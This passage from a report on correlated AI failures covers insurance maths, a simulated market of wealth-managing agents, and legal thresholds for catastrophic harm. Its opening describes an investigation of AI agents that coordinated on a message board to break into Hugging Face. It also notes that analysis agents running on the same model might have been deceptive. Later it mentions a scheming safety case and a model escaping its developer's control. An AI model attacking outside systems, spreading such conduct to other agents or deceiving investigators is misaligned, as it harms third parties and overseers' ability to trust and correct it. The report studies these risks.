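OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method favours agents that took part, and the transcripts it found contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators noted these limits in their draft, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the final collection, the investigators tried to trace 100 random messages from the board and found the likely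 author of 99.

The transcripts were so long that AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. They made errors, some of which the investigators noticed only later. METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the agents in the attack coordinated, which would make contagion look stronger than it was. Agents running on the same model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis were deceptive.

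The investigators also had to reconstruct the times of most actions. In a check against about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors of a few minutes don't matter for a rise that took hours, but they could reverse the order of two posts made minutes apart.

Late detection also left gaps in the record. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board around 26 May, and responders connected a security alert on 27 June to similar activity but advised that the test could continue. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the server, which erased the earlier messages. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so it has a detailed record of one very large cascade and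 hardly any record of the smaller ones that may have come before it. Samples like this make R look too high.

A controlled experiment with the same model is not possible for now, because OpenAI shut the model down and restricted access to it. OpenAI could still search its logs for agents that ran on the same model, with impossible tasks and similar amounts of time, but never read the board. If few of them tried to break into Hugging Face, the case for contagion would be much stronger.

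## From reach to total loss: how insurers, finance and law use the estimates

An operator's total loss depends on how many deployments fail and what each failure costs. If N deployments fail in a month, at costs X₁, X₂ and so on, the total is

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is random too, so nobody knows in advance how many terms the sum will have. If the costs are independent of one another and of N, then

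E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

Var(S) = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

The first term of the variance comes from not knowing what each failure will cost, and the second from not knowing how many there will be. Suppose the fleet of 1,000 deployments averages ten failures a month, and a failure costs $10,000 on average with a standard deviation of $20,000. The mean total is $100,000 a month. If deployments fail independently, the standard deviation of the total is about $71,000, and about 80% of the variance comes from the costs. With a failure correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about $322,000, and 96% of the variance comes from the number of failures, so better data on costs would hardly improve the forecast.

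The costs of failures can also be correlated, because one fault tends to cause the same kind of damage everywhere. If every failure in a given month costs the same amount, and only that amount varies from month to month, the mean is still $100,000 but the standard deviation rises to about $735,000.

When the number of failures and the cost per failure both have heavy tails, the total's tail is as heavy as the heavier of the two. If the number of failures has a tail exponent α of 1.2 and the cost per failure has one of 2, the total also has an exponent of 1.2, and the largest totals mostly come from huge numbers of failures at ordinary costs.

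### The limits of diversification

An insurer covers many such total losses at once and relies on them to average out. If n policies have equally variable losses with pairwise correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is that of a single policy divided by the square root of the effective number of policies. As n grows, it falls towards √ρ times the single-policy value, but not below it. When a power-law tail makes the standard deviation infinite, the width of the middle half of outcomes can replace it. For independent policies, this width scales roughly as n^(1/α − 1).

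| Number of policies | Independent, ordinary tails | ρ = 0.01 | Independent, α = 1.5 | Independent, α = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 128 |

In the last column, which uses the exponent for the number of victims in cyber events, each added policy makes the average less predictable. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn of this case, in which new policies add exposure to catastrophe faster than they add premiums. This happens only when α is below 1. Insurers can avoid it by capping what each policy pays, since capped payouts have a finite variance, but all the policies could still pay out at once.

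Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. The expected cost is $100,000 a year per policy. If claims are independent, there will be at most 21 claims in 99.9% of years, so $210 million is enough to pay them. If one upstream fault triggers every claim, the insurer needs $10 billion. If investors want 5% a year for tying up that money, their return adds about $10,000 to the annual price of each policy in the first case and $500,000 in the second. Many customers would rather go without cover than pay six times their expected loss.

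### Which conditions of insurability fail

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, test AI risks against six conditions for private insurance. Losses should be random, assessable, independent and limited in size, the premium should be acceptable to both insurer and policyholder, and the policyholder should not cause the loss on purpose. They judge that hallucination, meaning false statements by a model, meets all six. The failure of a model that many policyholders share is random and unintended, and insurers can partly assess its probability from providers' incident reports. It fails the other three conditions because claims arrive together, the maximum loss grows with the number of users, and a premium that covered that maximum would be unaffordable.

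The two risks overlap. One of Leung and colleagues' examples of an upstream failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on a certain kind of request. Hallucinations are therefore close to independent only when they are ordinary errors, and an insurer that covers them also covers the faulty update unless the contract separates the two. The insurer's maximum loss is limited to the sum of its policy limits, but that sum may be more than it can pay.

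Leung and colleagues also compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the public positions insurers had taken, 53% explicitly provided cover, 28% were ambiguous and 20% were exclusions. These figures describe marketing and filings, not paid claims. No product covered losses that accumulate across many policyholders from one upstream failure.

### Low so far, but rising

Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues argue that it has been contained so far because each big provider runs several model families, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and developers rebuild their software so often that old flaws don't last. The flaws that researchers have found in shared models and tools have not yet caused a major loss. But three providers account for over 80% of deployments, companies' spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300%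 in 2025, and agents increasingly move money.

The argument's reasons for reassurance are weaker than its reasons for worry. A backup helps when a service stops, because everyone notices, but it helps much less when a model keeps producing plausible wrong answers, which Trout and colleagues themselves describe as a common way for agents to fail. Frequent rebuilding removes old flaws, but each new version may introduce a shared one. The lack of a major loss is also weak evidence, since an event with a 5% chance each year has an 86% chance of not happening in three years.

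Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even a reliable rate, like the 1% in the fleet example, would be compatible with any degree of correlation between incidents. The lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has an interest in showing that these risks are insurable.

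### Exclusions and scenarios

Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers did not account for AI when they set the premiums for those policies, and many don't know how much of the risk they hold. Swiss Re warns in cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* that one outage can also lead to claims under several kinds of policy at once. An insurer that checks each line of business separately will therefore miss part of its exposure.

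Many insurers are responding with exclusions. Standard wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one upstream failure.

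Insurers that cover AI agents mostly exclude large outages at model providers and keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Such an exclusion is hard to enforce without good records. If an agent gives ruinous advice, the insurer needs logs to determine whether the provider's model, the customer's instructions or a bad document caused it.

Past claims are a poor guide for setting prices because the technology changes faster than claims arrive. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* describes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on scenarios. To build a scenario, the insurer imagines a specific event, such as a provider's faulty update that goes unnoticed for a week, and works out which customers it would affect. If 400 of 1,000 customers use that provider,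 30% of them suffer harm and the average claim after limits is $2 million, the event would cost the insurer $240 million. At an assumed probability of 1% a year, it adds $2.4 million to the expected yearly cost.

The cost of the scenario is easier to defend than its probability, which is usually a judgement. The scenario's boundaries are also uncertain. A hurricane insurer can limit how many houses it covers on one coast, but Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* points out that AI failures have no clear limits in place or time. The nearest equivalent to a coast is a provider or a model version, so insurers need to know which ones their customers use.

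Catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster happens, could supply more capital. Leung and colleagues think no such bonds have appeared for AI because nobody has agreed on what should trigger them. A provider's outage would be an easy trigger to observe, but it may not match policyholders' losses. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, which would need government support.

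### The Zurich and St. Gallen report

In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, which warns companies against treating different suppliers as independent. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) describes the report's two mechanisms, concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, so one outage hits them all. Correlation means that they use different systems that fail in similar ways because they rely on similar data, designs or assumptions.

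Correlation is harder for an insurer to detect because there may be no outage connecting the losses, which may appear over time as complaints, lawsuits and regulatory action at companies with no visible link. For example, if three hiring systems from different suppliers all reject the same kind of qualified applicant, the claims could arrive years apart and look unrelated.

Zurich commissioned the report, which rests on 50 interviews conducted between July and September 2026, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Interviews can show what insurers worry about but not how strong the correlation is. The error correlations discussed earlier support the warning, but using several suppliers usually still reduces risk, so the claim in Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* that diversification gives false security is too strong.

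### Agents that manage wealth

In financial markets, agents that act at the same time also affect one another by moving prices. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI agents manage clients' savings. Each agent forms a view of 20 stocks, proposes a portfolio, checks the portfolio's risk and trades. The simulation uses American stock returns from 1990 to 2022, and its main version gives the agents 5% of the market.

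Kohli first calculates how many independent investors the agents' views amount to. For a very large number of clients, the effective number is

1 / ((1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H))

Here h is the share of the variation in views that is specific to each client, c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. The answer is 2.0 when h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the value of H that Kohli calculates from chatbot usage in September 2026. Even if every client had a different provider, the answer would be only 3.5.

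In the simulation, market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules that cut a client's holdings when prices become more volatile or losses pass a limit. Many agents follow such rules, and their sales can push prices down further and trigger more sales. The agents' similar views did not cause market-wide selling, because an agent that dislikes one stock usually buys another, which moves money around within the market.

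Kohli measured severe selling by the size of five-day market fall that the agents met or exceeded 1% of the time. The table shows how much each change altered the size of that fall, with 95% ranges.

| Change | Effect on severe selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant provider | 0% (±5) |
| More personalised views | +6% (±3) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A daily cap on agents' trading in times of stress | −35% (±4) |
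| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% (±6) |
| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% (±4) |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Once agents traded more slowly and by different rules, the cap applied on only 0.7% of days, compared with 15% when it was the only measure.

When one provider's model was mistakenly pessimistic, the market fell by at most 1.05% if that provider had 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% if it had 10%. When every provider made the same mistake, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how clients were divided. Splitting clients among providers therefore limits the effect of one provider's error but not of an error they all share.

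Kohli also concludes that concentration causes crowding in individual stocks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Agents with stronger views caused larger swings in individual stocks, and personalised views reduced the swings, but switching to ten equal providers had no clear effect.

These results qualify Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit shared dependence on any one model before problems occur. In Kohli's market, that would help against a faulty model but not against identical risk rules, and a regulator who watched only market shares would miss the danger from identical rules. Across 240 simulated markets, an index based on the agents' total trading, price volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in later severe selling, while provider concentration explained none.

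The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and nobody yet has data on how language-model agents trade together. The finding that shared rules matter more than shared views is plausible for diversified savers, but it could fail for agents that can hold mostly cash, because shared pessimism would lead them to leave the market.

### When the law calls a harm catastrophic

Laws on advanced AI also depend on estimates of total harm, since some duties apply only to risks above a certain size. The table compares two American laws and the European Union's AI Act with the definition of "severe harm" used in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The paper adopted this definition because Google DeepMind had not provided one.

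| Text | People | Money | Must come from a single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | not stated |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | no number | no number | no |
| *Lessons from External Review* | 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties | more than $1 billion | yes |

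New York later amended its act to follow California's more closely. Both states also limit the definition to certain kinds of harm. California's covers a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An update that gave millions of people bad financial advice would probably not qualify, however much it cost them.

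The EU's definition of systemic risk comes closest to the idea of spread. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that use the model. The definition covers many small harms but sets no minimum number. The act has a separate category for serious incidents, which can include a single death.

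California's SB 53 does not define "a single incident", so it is unclear whether small harms across thousands of deployments count together toward its threshold. Suppose a fault leads unsupervised agents to take $2,000 from each of 600,000 users in a way that would be theft if a person did it. The total of $1.2 billion passes the threshold if the losses count as one incident, but each loss falls far below it if they count separately.

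In ordinary language, an incident happens at a particular time and place, which favours counting the thefts separately. Counting by cause suits the law's purpose better, because the developer controls the shared fault and can prevent all the thefts by fixing it. *Lessons from External Review* seems to count by cause. One of its two examples of severe harm is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers. (The other, Knight Capital's trading loss, was less than half the paper's $1 billion threshold.) But counting by cause needs some limit on time and causation, or a minor defect in a popular product could eventually count as a catastrophe.

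Insurance contracts use an aggregation clause to determine when several claims count as one event. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify what must connect the claims. Suppose a company's policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $10 million limit, both per event, and one fault leads to 1,000 claims against the company. If each claim is for $30,000, the insurer pays nothing when they count separately and $10 million when they count as one event. If each is for $100,000, it pays $50 million when they count separately and $10 million when they count as one event. Neither the insurer nor the company can know in advance which way of counting will favour it.

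### What each measure changes

Isolation, such as limiting which files agents can read from one another, lowers R. It does not stop a faulty update, which can reach every deployment without passing from one agent to another.

Staged release limits how many deployments such an update can reach before someone notices the fault. Its value depends on the size of the first stage and how often the fault appears. If a fault appears in 5% of deployments within a week, a first stage of 10 deployments has a 40% chance of revealing it and a first stage of 100 has a 99% chance. If it appears in 0.1% of deployments, a first stage of 100 has a 10% chance. Staged release also fails when nobody is checking for the fault, as in OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

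Moving deployments to other models lowers the correlation between them, as different risk rules did for the wealth agents' trades. Approval steps lower the chance that a failure causes harm. Monitoring and rollback shorten the harm but can't undo an unrecoverable payment or the leak of a secret. Nagaraj and Lee prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but their proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action in time. That assumption doesn't hold where a person must approve each large payment beforehand.

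Coverage caps reduce only the insurer's share of the loss. Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with α = 1.1, so the mean is $11 million. A policy with a $10 million limit covers 92% of losses in full, but the insurer pays only about $3.1 million on average. The remaining 72% of the expected loss falls on the policyholder or, if the policyholder goes bankrupt, on the people it harmed.

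Exclusions can add to society's loss if insurers introduce them suddenly after a disaster. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, major construction projects stopped and airlines grounded flights until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers, investors and customers all pulled back at the same time.
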